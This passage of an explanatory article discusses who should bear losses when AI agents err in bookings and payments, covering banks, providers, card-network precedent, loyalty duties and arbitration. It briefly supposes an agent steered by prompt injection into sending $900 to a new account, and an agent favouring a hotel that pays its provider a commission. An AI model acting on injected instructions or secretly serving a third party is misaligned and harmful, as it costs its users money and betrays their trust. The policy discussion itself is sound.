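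The provider shouldn't necessarily pay if the family never told the agent which weekend they wanted. The family could easily have prevented the mistake, although the agent could also have asked. The bank is a poor candidate to bear the loss either way, since it can't tell from a card payment which weekend is right. But if a prompt injection makes the agent send $900 to a new account in the middle of the night, the bank might be able to delay the payment more easily than the customer could detect the injection. Making the customer responsible for everything an agent does ignores these differences.

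The payment card industry has used liability in this way before. When American shops and banks were moving to chip cards, the card networks made whichever side had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave both sides a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule might make a shop pay if it failed to check an agent's signed mandate. But it is much easier to establish whether a shop has a chip reader than whether an agent should have realised that a family wanted to walk to the beach.

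Some regulators would put more of the loss on AI companies. At the November conference mentioned earlier, a New York enforcement attorney said that providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. Providers are well placed to improve their agents and can spread the cost across many users. But if they had to pay, they might ask for confirmation much more often or refuse to book anything non-refundable. Some users might also falsely claim they gave different instructions, though a reliable record of the conversation would make that harder.

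Wagman also proposes a duty of loyalty, which would require AI agents to serve their users' interests. Human agents often have this duty already. An estate agent acting for a homebuyer, for example, generally has to disclose any payment from someone else and get the buyer's consent. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that if the law doesn't count software as an agent, the software might not owe its user the same loyalty. It could then favour a hotel that pays its provider a commission.

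Consumer protection law may already forbid some of this. Attendees at the association's symposium suggested that a company could be deceiving customers if it claimed to act for them but hid its loyalty to someone else. Wagman wants clearer rules on disclosing paid influence, and independent checks that an agent has followed its user's instructions. These measures would help if the agent chose the distant hotel for a commission, but not if a loyal agent misread the map. A duty to take reasonable care would fit that case better.

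Companies may settle some of these questions before legislators do. Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers, and the Consumer Bankers Association suggests the industry could create private rules like those of the card networks. Such rules could be quick to adopt and could protect customers more than federal law requires, as the networks' zero-liability promises do. But Wagman doubts companies will divide losses well, because each would prefer someone else to pay. Customers would also have little influence over the rules unless regulators or consumer groups joined the negotiations.

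Customers need an affordable way to enforce whatever rules apply. Wells Fargo's May agreement sent most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and did not allow class actions. Providers of online tools commonly use similar terms. Few people would hire a lawyer on their own over $31 worth of eggs, even if thousands of others had lost money in the same way.
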